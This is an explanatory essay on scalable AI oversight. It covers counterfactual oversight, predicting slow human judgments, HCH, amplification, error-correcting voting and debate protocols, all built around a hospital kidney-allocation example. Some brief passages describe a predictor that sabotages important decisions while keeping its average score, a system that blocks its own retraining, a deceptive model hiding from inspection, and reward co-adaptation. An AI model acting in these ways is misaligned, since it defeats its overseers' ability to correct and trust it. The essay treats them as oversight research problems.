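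Rare disasters are harder still to find. If 1,000 of the ten million decisions would be disastrous, the expected number among the reviewed ones is 0.01, so there is about a 99% chance that the panel never sees one. Christiano accordingly treats the case where no small group of decisions matters much as a separate and easier problem, which he calls the low-stakes setting. The aim there is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as people want, within a constant multiple of

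ρ × k × √T

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. With a hundred times as many decisions, this bound grows only tenfold, so the permitted loss per decision falls to a tenth. The bound is useless if one mistake can cost everything, or if a system can use the time before retraining to stop the retraining.

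A predictor can have a good average score and still fail on every case that matters. *Online guarantees and AI control* describes a predictor that beats any human at forecasting some trivial detail. It gains a point each time it forecasts the detail well, then loses that point by giving a completely wrong answer on an important decision, so its total score stays as good as a human's. Christiano considers this very unnatural behavior for a predictor. He suggests ruling it out by also requiring the predictor to do as well as any simple modification of itself, though he calls this fix unsatisfying. The predictor would fail that requirement because a version modified to use human judgment on the important decisions would score much better.

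The hospital can also give different drafts different chances of review. It might give a draft a 50% chance if it would exclude a whole group of patients and a 0.1% chance otherwise, then divide each error by that draft's chance of review. The estimate of total error stays unbiased, and the panel spends more of its time on drafts where mistakes would be serious. However, this requires someone to recognize the dangerous drafts before the panel sees them.

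Christiano points out that with a strong predictor, any failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake the overseer would also have made. He proposes testing the predictions by recording the circumstances of a decision, then seeing whether a model or a person better predicts the outcome of an extended deliberation about it. If the model does, the objection to automating the decision becomes much weaker.

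### The 2018 attempt to predict slow judgments

Evans and colleagues tried to train such a predictor from a few slow judgments and many fast ones. They built two tasks in which a quick guess is somewhat informative and further thought should help. In the Fermi task, people judged without looking anything up whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a political statement was true and could search the web. The verdicts of professional fact-checkers served as the right answers for this second task.

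Each person gave a probability for each question three times. On Fermi questions they had 15 seconds, then another 60 to revise, then another 180. On Politifact questions the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Even the slow judgments therefore took at most about four minutes on Fermi questions and eight on Politifact, and people could stop early.

The team collected more than 25,000 judgments from over 800 people, including 18,577 about 2,379 Fermi questions and 7,974 about 1,769 political statements. Most participants were volunteers, because the team had struggled to find a way to pay crowd workers that rewarded effort without tempting them to look up the answers. The median person answered only five questions on each task.

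The dataset had a slow judgment for every fast one, so the researchers hid most of the slow ones to simulate a developer who can collect only a few. They kept the slow judgment for 10% of person-question pairs under light masking and 3% under heavy masking. The algorithms then had to predict slow judgments held back for testing. For each of these, the researchers removed the same person's medium judgment on that question from the training data, and 80% of the time they removed the fast one too.

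The table gives the average squared error, with probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower is better.

| Prediction method | Politifact: all / 10% / 3% of slow labels | Fermi: all / 10% / 3% of slow labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.127 / 0.130 / 0.133 | 0.115 / 0.125 / 0.134 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.124 / 0.126 / 0.127 | 0.102 / 0.113 / 0.112 |
| Neural network, straight-line change over time | 0.131 / 0.135 / 0.135 | 0.137 / 0.141 / 0.141 |
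| Neural network | 0.130 / 0.131 / 0.129 | 0.136 / 0.136 / 0.138 |
| Bayesian regression | 0.123 / 0.126 / 0.127 | 0.098 / 0.107 / 0.114 |
| Right answer, full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| Right answer, people's average confidence | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| Always guess 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |

With every slow training label available, the best method had 10% less error than always guessing 50% on Politifact, and 29% less on Fermi. With 3% of the labels, the reductions were 7% and 19%. The small loss on Politifact is weak evidence that faster labels can replace slow ones, because even with all the slow labels the best method was only slightly more accurate than guessing 50%. Always guessing 50% gave an error of 0.137, a typical miss of about 37 percentage points, and the best method's error of 0.123 corresponds to about 35.

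The Bayesian regression did best in most columns, even though it ignored the wording of the question and the identity of the person. It predicted each answer from other people's answers to the same question. Such a method has no data to use when nobody has answered the question yet, which is always the case when an estimator scores a newly written transplant rule.

The two methods with access to the right answers show how predicting a judgment differs from predicting the truth. Giving the right answer with full confidence did far worse than always guessing 50%, because people were often unsure or mistaken. Predicting people's average confidence in true statements for the true ones, and in false statements for the false ones, did much better. Similarly, an estimator of the panel's verdict would have to learn both the facts about kidneys and when the panel hesitates.

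Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was probably a poor test of the idea. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the team had hoped. They couldn't separate real differences between people from noise, and couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally skilled. The answers also carried little information, since many questions were so easy that people said 95–100% or so hard that they said 50–55%. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms couldn't learn which kinds of question people find difficult. The team also tried language models, but had trouble training them on so little data without overfitting.

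For a second attempt, they recommended tasks that need more research and on which answers improve gradually with more work. They also wanted more answers per person, richer responses than a single probability, and perhaps millions of questions with mostly fast judgments. They had started a third task, in which researchers rated how useful machine-learning papers were for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

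The language-model problem has changed most since then. Current models encode far more facts about whales and politicians than those of 2018, and on Politifact, the method that combined right answers with people's average confidence beat every algorithm in the table. The short time limits remain a problem for applying the results to long deliberation. According to Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, one slow label could take five hours, about 37 times the longest limit in the experiment.

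### Simulating the deliberation instead

A developer with a strong language model might skip the human reviews and have the model simulate the panel. Deliberative polls offer a way to test whether this works. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced materials, have them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The organizers want to learn what the public would think with more time and information, so the final survey provides an affordable judgment on a policy question.

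In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a 2017 South Korean poll about whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among real participants who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after the study materials and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. For each of six language models, the researchers created 498 simulated citizens from real survey records, gave them summaries of the arguments, and had them debate in groups of six.

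Among the simulated citizens, initial support for resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After the debate, it ranged from 31% to 49%, and all six models had a majority for halting construction. Simulated citizens who saw only their own remarks ended within nine points of those who debated, so most of the change didn't require a discussion. All six models correctly named the panel's real recommendation when the researchers asked for it directly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the result.

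The simulated people also disagreed with each other too little. In a separate survey, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 4–8% of the time, while two simulated people from one such group did so 46–47% of the time with the researchers' main model. A hospital that measured disagreement with simulated panels would greatly underestimate how much real panels disagree.

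Jang and colleagues used models that were not trained on earlier panels' verdicts, were given five facts about each citizen, and had a much more limited discussion than the real one. Their results are a good reason to keep the randomly sampled human reviews, but they are weaker evidence about an estimator that has been trained on several hundred real verdicts and only has to predict the next one.

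Letting a single model think for longer isn't a substitute for a person's slow judgment either, because a model that doesn't start with people's quick errors can't show how people would correct them. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compares reasoning models with matched non-reasoning models on six biases that psychologists attribute to fast thinking. Only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, appeared in the human direction. Four of the other five leaned the opposite way in every model tested.

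*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports more encouraging evidence. Small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made better judgments on several tasks after discussing their answers, provided the models came from different families. One of these was an evaluation task scored against a human expert's verdict. Such discussion helps a developer who needs a better guess at an expert's conclusion and doesn't mind whether the models reach it the way the expert would.

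### Training on labels of mixed quality

The 2018 team hoped to treat fast judgments as noisy versions of slow ones. *REALM* (2026) gives a way to do this when some annotators are more reliable than others, by learning each annotator's reliability along with the task. If the model gives answer y the probability P(y), and there are K possible answers, then the chance that annotator i writes down y is

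β × P(y) + (1 − β) / K

where β is the annotator's reliability, from 0 for pure guessing to 1 for a perfect expert. Suppose the model is 90% confident that the panel would prefer Draft B, and a rater has a reliability of 0.6. With two possible answers, the chance that this rater picks Draft B is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 / 2 = 74%. Training adjusts the reliabilities and the model together until they fit the labels.

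The formula assumes that unreliable annotators guess at random. If all the one-minute raters prefer short drafts, they will tend to agree with each other, and the method may score their agreement as expertise. Detecting this shared bias would require some slow verdicts.

Other studies train a strong model on labels from a weaker one and measure how much of the possible improvement the strong model achieves. A score of 0% means it does no better than its weak teacher, and 100% means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds a classifier that estimates whether the strong model already knows the answer to a question. With GPT-2 as the teacher, this method scored 65% on science questions, compared with 61% for a strong earlier method. It scored 35% compared with 27% on questions about everyday situations, and 15% compared with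 −11% on a set of yes-or-no questions. *Trust Functions* (2026) takes a related approach, estimating before training begins which weak labels to trust. These scores can be computed only where somebody has the correct labels, and they vary so much between tasks that it is risky to assume a score for a new one.

Correcting a cheap judge for a known bias can also make it less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that adjusting for a preference for long answers helped when length was unrelated to quality. But on a set of machine-written summaries, where people also scored longer ones higher, the adjustment reduced the share of the best summaries that the judge identified from 0.52 to 0.43. Before correcting its one-minute raters' preference for the short draft, the hospital would need panel verdicts to tell whether that preference comes from laziness or is one the panel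 shares.

### Splitting the budget

Cheap predictions can also make a small number of reviews more informative. Prediction-powered inference is a family of statistical methods that, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes it, combines a few clean labels with many imperfect ones. Suppose the hospital has 20,000 pairs of drafts, reviews 200 at random, and wants to know the average verdict the panel would give over all of them. The basic estimate is

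average prediction over all pairs + average of (panel verdict − prediction) over the reviewed pairs

If the predictions average 62%, and the panel's verdicts on the reviewed pairs average 4 points lower than the predictions for those pairs, the estimate is 58%. Subtracting the 4 points removes the estimator's bias, however large it is. Good predictions make the result more precise. If the panel's verdicts have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the differences between verdicts and predictions have a standard deviation of 10, the 200 reviews give as precise an estimate as 200 × (25/10)² = 1,250 reviews without predictions.

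Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested a related method on five chatbot versions' answers to 4,961 prompts. They scored every answer with a cheap judge model and a sample with a judge 16 times as expensive, then fitted a curve to predict the expensive scores from the cheap ones. With expensive labels for 5% of the answers, the method ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost. Its accuracy averaged 94% across all the settings they tried. When they used the cheap scores without converting them, the nominal 95% confidence intervals missed the true value in all 50 runs.

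One of the five chatbots was deliberately unhelpful, and the curve, fitted to answers from a normal chatbot, rated it much too highly. A small sample of expensive labels for that chatbot exposed the problem. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking every new system this way, and counterfactual oversight does so automatically as long as it keeps selecting new cases at random. But their expensive judge was GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a few expensive labels can correct a cheap judge, but not how well this works when the labels come from people who have deliberated for days.

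They also give a square-root rule for dividing the money. In its simplest form, suppose the uncertainty is A/n + B/m, where n is the number of cheap scores, m is the number of expensive labels, and A and B measure how much each source contributes. If a cheap score costs a and an expensive label costs b, the best ratio is

m / n = √((B / A) × (a / b))

If A = B and an expensive label costs 16 times as much as a cheap score, the developer should buy one label for every four scores. If a panel review costs 10,000 times as much as a prediction, the ratio falls to one review for every 100 predictions, but reviews still take up 99% of the money.

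Other methods combine several sources. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, balance a cheap, often inaccurate rater against an expensive, more accurate one. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) shows why dividing queries evenly among judges is usually wasteful, since a small specialized judge may be more reliable than a costly general one on some topics. In *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the best plan shifts from cheap proxies to more accurate and expensive predictors as the budget grows. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) comes closest to Christiano's coin, because it uses an independent random draw to determine whether to buy each human label, with odds that depend on the case, the price and the budget.

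The hospital also has to decide whether a second panel should review the same pair. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that, for finding the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers, collecting one noisy label on each of many cases is better than collecting several labels on each of fewer cases. The hospital should follow this advice when choosing between two estimators, but it would still need some repeat reviews to learn how often panels disagree.

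These methods estimate averages or choose between systems, and an average can be accurate even when many labels are wrong. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) set out to guarantee, with 95% probability, that no more than 5% of the labels in a whole dataset are wrong. Their method collects expert labels for a random sample to estimate how the model's errors relate to its stated confidence. It then accepts the model's labels above a certain confidence and sends the rest to experts.

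On three text-labelling tasks, GPT-4o alone was wrong 19–38% of the time. The method met the 5% target on all three, but saved only 14–28% of the expert labels. On the task with the smallest saving, choosing between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each item raised the saving to 42%. Both models are now old, and a stronger one with better-calibrated confidence would save more. With a saving of 28%, though, the hospital's panel would still review 14,400 of the 20,000 pairs, or 576,000 hours of work at 40 hours each.

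## Building a long judgment out of short ones

Counterfactual oversight trains an estimator to predict a 40-hour review, so at best it matches the panel that does the review. A recursive method lets the reviewers consult the estimator while they work. Better estimates then lead to better reviews, which the estimator learns to predict. In the ideal limit this process approaches HCH, although nobody runs more than one layer of its tree.

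### One consultation in a hundred

Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, another essay from Christiano's blog, describes an early version that uses the oracle J, which gives a person's considered judgment. R(Q, J) is the answer the person reaches on question Q after a few days with J's help. As with HCH, J(Q) must equal R(Q, J) for every question. Anyone who can compute J can find R(Q, J) just by giving the person a few days with it.

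To find J, Christiano assumes a very good prediction algorithm that reads a log of questions and answers and predicts the next entry. J(Q) is its prediction of what comes after Q. For 99% of questions, the machine makes this one prediction and stops. For the other 1%, chosen at random, it does more:

1. The machine answers the question with a prediction, as usual.
2. It picks a second question for training.
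3. The person spends a few days on the training question and consults J as often as they like. Each consultation takes a single prediction.
4. The machine adds the training question and the person's answer to the log.

If the predictions were perfect, J(Q) would equal R(Q, J), because the entry after each question in the log is always the person's own answer.

Christiano's first attempt drew the training questions uniformly at random, which doesn't work because almost every random file is gibberish. A predictor could be right about 99.999% of such files and wrong about every question anyone cares about. The person might also behave oddly if 100,000 coin flips happened to spell out a sensible question about scientific method.

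His second attempt also trains the algorithm to predict which questions J receives. It draws the training questions from those predictions, so these resemble the real ones, including the small questions people ask along the way. For the kidney drafts, the algorithm would train on "how many patients over 65 does Draft A pass over?" as well as "which draft is better?"

### Trainable versions of HCH

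Christiano later defined three versions of HCH that a developer could build.

| Version | What it outputs |
|---|---|
| HCHᴾ | Predictor P's guess at what a person would say if they could consult HCHᴾ |
| max-HCHᴬ | The answer that reinforcement learner A chooses to get the highest score from a person who can consult max-HCHᴬ |
| HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ | A market's estimate of what a person would say if they could consult HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ |

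In all three, the person consults the system being trained, not the ideal HCH. A developer can therefore have a real person consult the current system, collect an answer or a score, and train on it.

Christiano also considered a learner that picks whichever answer the ideal HCH would score highest. He thought this much more likely to lead to good actions than max-HCHᴬ. But conventional training would need the scores that the ideal HCH would give, and nobody can supply them. The hospital can ask a surgeon to score a draft with the current model's help, but the ideal score would have to come from an endless tree of surgeons.

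None of the substitutes can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano guessed that max-HCHᴬ would probably make full use of its learner's abilities, but he was less confident about the other two. He was also unsure whether the systems would keep reflecting the person's judgment, since a guarded person makes the system safer but less capable. Another problem with max-HCHᴬ is that the person relies on advice from a system that optimizes for high scores from people.

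Comparing HCHᴾ's answer with that of a real person who consults it measures only prediction error. It doesn't measure the extrapolation gap, which is the difference between that person's answer and the ideal HCH's answer.

### Amplification and distillation

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the predictor's version into a training procedure. Amplification combines a person and several copies of the current model into a team that answers better than one copy could. Distillation trains the model to give the team's answer on its own. Four processes run at the same time:

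1. A person receives a question, asks the model X a fixed number of subquestions, and writes an answer. The developer records every choice the person makes.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict the person's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes the person's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to produce these answers directly.

At first X answers at random, so a surgeon who consults it can answer only what they already know. X learns those simple answers. The surgeon can then combine them to answer slightly harder questions. X learns these answers too, and the range of questions it can handle slowly widens.

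Training a model could save a lot of human time. Suppose each of ten rounds of training uses 2,000 answers from people, at 15 minutes each. That comes to 5,000 hours, less than a quarter of what the ten-level tree needs for one verdict, and the trained model can then guess the verdict on every pair of drafts.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, using a hand-written program as the expert instead of a person. In one task, the model is given a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position, and has to compute where an item ends up after up to 63 applications. To find the result of 13 applications, the expert queries the model for the item's position after six, queries it again for the position six applications later, and then applies the rule once. The other tasks included finding the shortest path through a network and working out the value of a variable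 from a chain of definitions.

The model learned all five tasks without receiving the right answers to the hard questions. At worst it needed modestly more training steps than a model that learned from right answers, and about twice as much computation per question. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the expert, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of right answers, so learning to split a question took far fewer examples than learning to solve it.

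Accuracy fell slightly with each level of recursion. The team could answer a question at one depth only if X correctly answered several questions at the depth below, and X was always a little less accurate than the team it imitated.

Christiano and colleagues say their experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways people do it. Someone also has to make sure the training questions cover every kind of subquestion the team will ask, which took little effort in these experiments. The finished model answers without working through the tree and may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Its answer to the kidney question therefore wouldn't come with a record of subquestions for the hospital to inspect.

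Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, adds that the procedure reaches HCH only with unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. In one version he analyses, a person uses the previous model's help between rounds to inspect the new model for deceptive or dangerous behaviour. He warns that a deceptive model might still be able to hide from a stronger inspector.

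### How mistakes add up

A tree of judgments may be fragile or sturdy, depending on how people combine the answers they receive. Suppose that any mistake among the 88,573 judgments in the ten-level tree ruins the verdict, and that each judgment independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake. The chance of a correct verdict is

(1 − 0.000001)^88,573 ≈ 91.5%

If one judgment in 100 is wrong, even a small tree of 121 judgments, with four levels below the top, comes out right only 30% of the time.

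Now suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and each person passes up the majority of three answers from below. A majority is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong. If each is wrong with probability e, this happens with probability 3e² − 2e³. Let s be the chance that a person slips and reports the opposite of what they should. The error rate one level up is then

e′ = s + (1 − 2s) × (3e² − 2e³)

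If s is 1%, the people at the bottom are wrong 1% of the time and everyone above them is wrong 1.03% of the time, however tall the tree is. About 886 people in the ten-level tree slip, but the verdict is still almost always right.

| Chance that each person errs | Wrong verdict if any mistake ruins it | Wrong verdict with majorities of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8.5% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 0.01% |
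| 1% | Almost 100% | 1.03% |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 14.6% |
| 20% | Almost 100% | 43% |

If people slip less than one time in six, the error rate settles somewhere below 50% as the number of levels grows. In the last row they slip more often than that, so every added level makes the verdict worse, until it is no better than a coin toss.

Three people who all answer the same question don't divide the work, however. A useful tree has to split questions and also survive mistakes. One way to do both is to have several people do each small job, and let them vote before anyone uses the result. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, collect votes until one answer leads by k. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the wrong answer wins with probability

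1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

If each person is right 99% of the time and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the chance of choosing the wrong answer is 1 / (1 + 99³), or about one in 970,000. Voting this way on every job in the ten-level tree would raise the chance of a correct verdict from practically zero to about 91%. It would take just over three votes per job on average, or about 271,000 judgments in all.

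Meyerson and colleagues tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. A 20-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that makes one mistake per thousand moves would soon go wrong. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini chose a single move and was given only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system accepted a move once it led by three votes, and it completed the puzzle without an error.

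The jobs had to be small. If each vote had covered 100 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only 37% of votes would have been entirely correct, and the system would have needed far more votes to find a winner. When each vote covers a single move, the lead needed to pick a winner grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

Voting works only if people or models make different mistakes. If 1% of the questions in the kidney tree mislead everyone who reads them, about 886 of its answers will be wrong however many votes are taken. Even in the Towers of Hanoi, the model got some moves wrong twice in a row more often than it would have if its errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding overlong and badly formatted replies reduced these repeated errors.

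Someone designing a deliberation should therefore avoid conclusions that depend on a long series of steps without redundancy. They can have several people do each job, word the question differently for each person, and reach important conclusions by more than one route. Ought argues that a method has to amplify reliability along with capability. It suggests keeping every part of the tree open to revision after the first answer, so that a later worker can correct a mistake and the correction can spread to everything that depended on it. Some proposals for checking a claim with a single model make this kind of stability a formal condition.

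### People solving problems in pieces

Experiments can test whether people can split real questions into small jobs. Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 people. Most used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, and gave people about 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought thought the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It later favoured limiting how much people could read and write, because the 90-second limit made them frantic.

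In a second experiment, programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles. Each had ten minutes and then left notes for the next. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four. In the longest chain, a one-line bug went unfixed through all 41 programmers, none of whom had time to track it down. But many of the participants were new to relay work, some couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, and 15 of the puzzles had fewer than five attempts, so the result is weak evidence about what a practised team could do.

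Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains why Ought switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of answers that experts had already written. Interesting tasks required enormous trees of subtasks, and checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In the new approach, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was being honest about a music review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and a new judge evaluated the experts' answers to each question in the same way. Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. One tree reached 42 subquestions, and 22 people worked on it for over two months without finishing.

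Ought (2020) ran a smaller experiment that was easier to score. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote claims about them that were almost certainly true or almost certainly false. They supported each claim with quotations and, in larger argument trees, with subclaims that had their own quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold.

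The analysis covers 49 trees and 2,722 judgments. A claim counted as true only if every step passed. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, with a median estimate of 50% for both true and false claims. After Ought chose the scoring rules that worked best for each kind of tree, accuracy was 55% for bare claims, 65% with quotations, and 69% with both quotations and subclaims. With the largest trees, 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones were accepted.

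Ought chose those rules after seeing the results, which makes the figures look better than they are. Under three other settings, accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%. The study also doesn't show whether the extra level of subclaims helped, and judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

The rule that every step must pass explains part of the pattern. The largest trees had 4.2 steps on average. If judges wrongly reject a sound step 10% of the time, only about 64% of true claims survive that many steps. The rule leads judges to reject false claims, since one bad step is enough, but it also leads them to reject many true ones.

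The false claims that passed are more worrying for anyone who hopes to check arguments in pieces. Nine passed under one scoring rule, and in eight of them judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing. One example was the claim that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from remarks scattered through the review but hard to show in one short quotation. Researchers studying debate found a similar problem, where a dishonest argument can have so many steps that nobody finds the false one.

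### Language models that call themselves

Language models now do much of this splitting themselves. A recursive agent is a model that can hand part of its task to a fresh copy of itself, which can do the same. Developers can often check the final result, for example by running a program's tests, but they usually have no correct answers against which to check the subtasks the model creates.

In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the parent copy of a model writes a rubric before the child copy starts work. The rubric lists weighted criteria for success, and the parent can't change it after seeing what the child does. The same model then scores the child's work against the rubric, and training uses that score as a reward. On two text-based benchmarks, the method beat strong recursive agents by 5.38 and 13.14 percentage points on average.

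The rubrics had to be trained against something outside the model. Lyu and colleagues ran several attempts at the same subtask, used a program or a separate judge to determine which had succeeded, and rewarded rubrics that ranked successes above failures. Rubrics from an untrained model helped little. If training had rewarded the rubrics only through the final result, the rubric writer and the solver could have adapted to each other, raising scores without improving the work. No program can tell which attempt at a kidney draft succeeded, so the hospital would need panels to judge the attempts, and the rubrics would miss whatever the panels missed.

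Recursion can also let a model apply its skills to longer tasks. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) links four tasks so that solving one reveals the next. A model trained only on single tasks can work through the sequence. The researchers also trained it to solve the first task and hand the rest to a new copy, so each task starts with a fresh context. As in the Towers of Hanoi, a program can check the answer to each task.

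Two reviews of the field treat the harder cases as unsettled. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that results from mathematics favour supervising individual steps when each step has a checkable answer, but open-ended work often has no such answers. It says it is too early to rank this approach against debate or training a hierarchy of reward models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses splitting "fuzzy" tasks, which people find hard to supervise, into parts that are easier to evaluate. Developers could use the parts to train a model directly, or to test whether a model trained on easier tasks has learned to do the hard one.

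### Whether insight comes in pieces

The main objection to the recursive route is that some problems need an insight that no sequence of short jobs will produce. Hubinger says that if the hardest tasks depend on flashes of insight that trees of people can't reproduce, a model trained to imitate such trees will fall short on those tasks. The million-move result is not evidence against this objection, because Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy and tested only whether it could carry it out. They did get promising early results on multiplying large numbers when models also chose how to split the problem.

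Christiano and colleagues reply that the collaboration doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model together do 10% better than one, their answer is still a useful training signal. The copies can also work one after another, so a problem doesn't need parts that can be solved at the same time. The trained model can approach the problem as a whole, which allows something like intuition.

Christiano's essay on considered judgment suggests another reply, which is to search for the insight. A person can divide all possible proposals into two groups, ask for the best in each, and compare the winners. Repeating this within each group eventually covers every proposal, so the person only has to recognize a good idea instead of coming up with it. Christiano warns that such a search may turn up an answer that is persuasive but wrong. That could easily happen, given that the film-review judges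 often failed to see that an argument had left something out.

A critic with experience of large organizations objected that good ways of dividing a problem are scarce. People who can't tell a real expert from an impressive fake also can't tell whom to trust to do it for them, and adding helpers doesn't solve this. A defender of HCH answered that this mostly shows HCH would be inefficient, since a careful team could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking. The team could also ask its helpers which questions it had overlooked. The critic replied that nobody can judge the helpers' list without already knowing what should be on it.

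For tasks that are hard to split, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) keeps the task whole and divides the supervision among experts in different fields. Each expert supplies complementary labels, which identify wrong answers without giving the right one. An immunologist might be able to tell that a kidney rule mishandles rejection risk without knowing which rule is best overall. The method doesn't depend on finding a good way to split the task, but an answer can pass every expert's check and still have a flaw that no single expert's field covers.

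Christiano raised a related doubt about whether the person doing the reasoning is capable enough. A 4-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would be no better than their first reaction, however many copies of themselves they could consult. Adults might do better because they know to ask how to approach a question and have time to use the answer. He compares this to computing with unreliable parts, where correction helps only if it removes more errors than it adds. In the majority tree, correction stops helping when the error rate at each step reaches one in six. Nobody knows the equivalent threshold for open-ended reasoning, or whether a person with 15 minutes would stay below it.

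## Checking the claim with two competing models

A model trained by amplification might answer, without working through the ten-level tree, that the tree would give Draft B 35%. Nobody will spend 22,000 hours checking that answer. Debate is a way to check such a claim with very little human judgment, by rewarding a second model for finding mistakes in the first model's answer.

### One disputed step out of 88,573

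To prove anything about debate, theorists describe the deliberation as a computation that sometimes asks a person a question. The program is the instructions for running the tree, and the person is a human-judgment oracle, a function that anyone can query without being able to see how it works. In the kidney tree, a query contains a question and the three answers from the level below, and the oracle returns what a person would conclude from them in 15 minutes.

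Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give a simple protocol for this setting. One model, the prover, makes a claim, and another, the critic, looks for a mistake in it:

1. The prover states the verdict and writes out all 88,573 answers in the tree, predicting what a person would say at each point.
2. The critic either accepts the verdict or names one answer that it thinks a person would not give.
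3. A person spends 15 minutes on that one question, using the answers that the prover wrote beneath it.
4. If the person reaches the prover's answer, the prover wins. Otherwise the critic wins.

The critic needs only 17 bits to identify a step, because 17 bits can distinguish 131,072 steps, while 16 bits can distinguish only 65,536. The person does 15 minutes of work instead of 22,000 hours.

The protocol works because a false verdict always depends on at least one faulty step. Suppose the prover's verdict differs from the one the real tree would have given. If the three answers just below the top are right, the faulty step is at the top. If one of them is wrong, the same reasoning applies to that answer and the three below it. At the bottom level people answer without help, so a wrong answer there is itself a faulty step. A critic that can find the faulty step therefore wins against any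 false verdict. If the prover has every step right, there is no faulty step for the critic to find.

For example, the prover might write that credit for waiting time favours no group of patients. One of the three answers beneath this is that some doctors put their patients on the list a year earlier than others do. A person can see, without reading anything else in the tree, that the conclusion doesn't follow.

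During training, the two models play this game against each other many times. They predict what people would say, so the developer needs human judgments only in step 3. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would have the models keep debating without a person, and would trust the prover's output unless the critic objects.

### What the theorems assume

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced this idea. In that version, two models propose answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. If the question is where the judge should go on holiday, one model might say Alaska and the other Bali. The model arguing for Alaska says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument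 rather than everything relevant, but each model has a reason to pick the line that matters most.

Their theorem replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the debate can last a polynomial number of turns and both sides play perfectly, such a judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

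Counting primes shows how a short debate can replace a long computation. There are 82,025 primes up to 1,048,576 (2²⁰). Suppose a model answers 82,026. It must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to its total, so at least one is wrong. Its opponent picks a half with a wrong count, the model splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and so on. After 20 splits, only a single number is in dispute, and the judge just has to check whether it is prime.

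The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. They also say that debate depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

Doubly-efficient debate, the subject of the 2023 paper, removes the need for unlimited computing power. If the deliberation takes T steps and each question to a person has length l, an honest debater needs on the order of T × log T computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The verifier needs about l × log T, and the number of human judgments stays constant however large T becomes. But the debaters must predict human judgments accurately, and a person must be able to check each step of the written argument. The result also applies when the model proposes its own plan, as long as it writes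 out a justification that a person can check in the same way.

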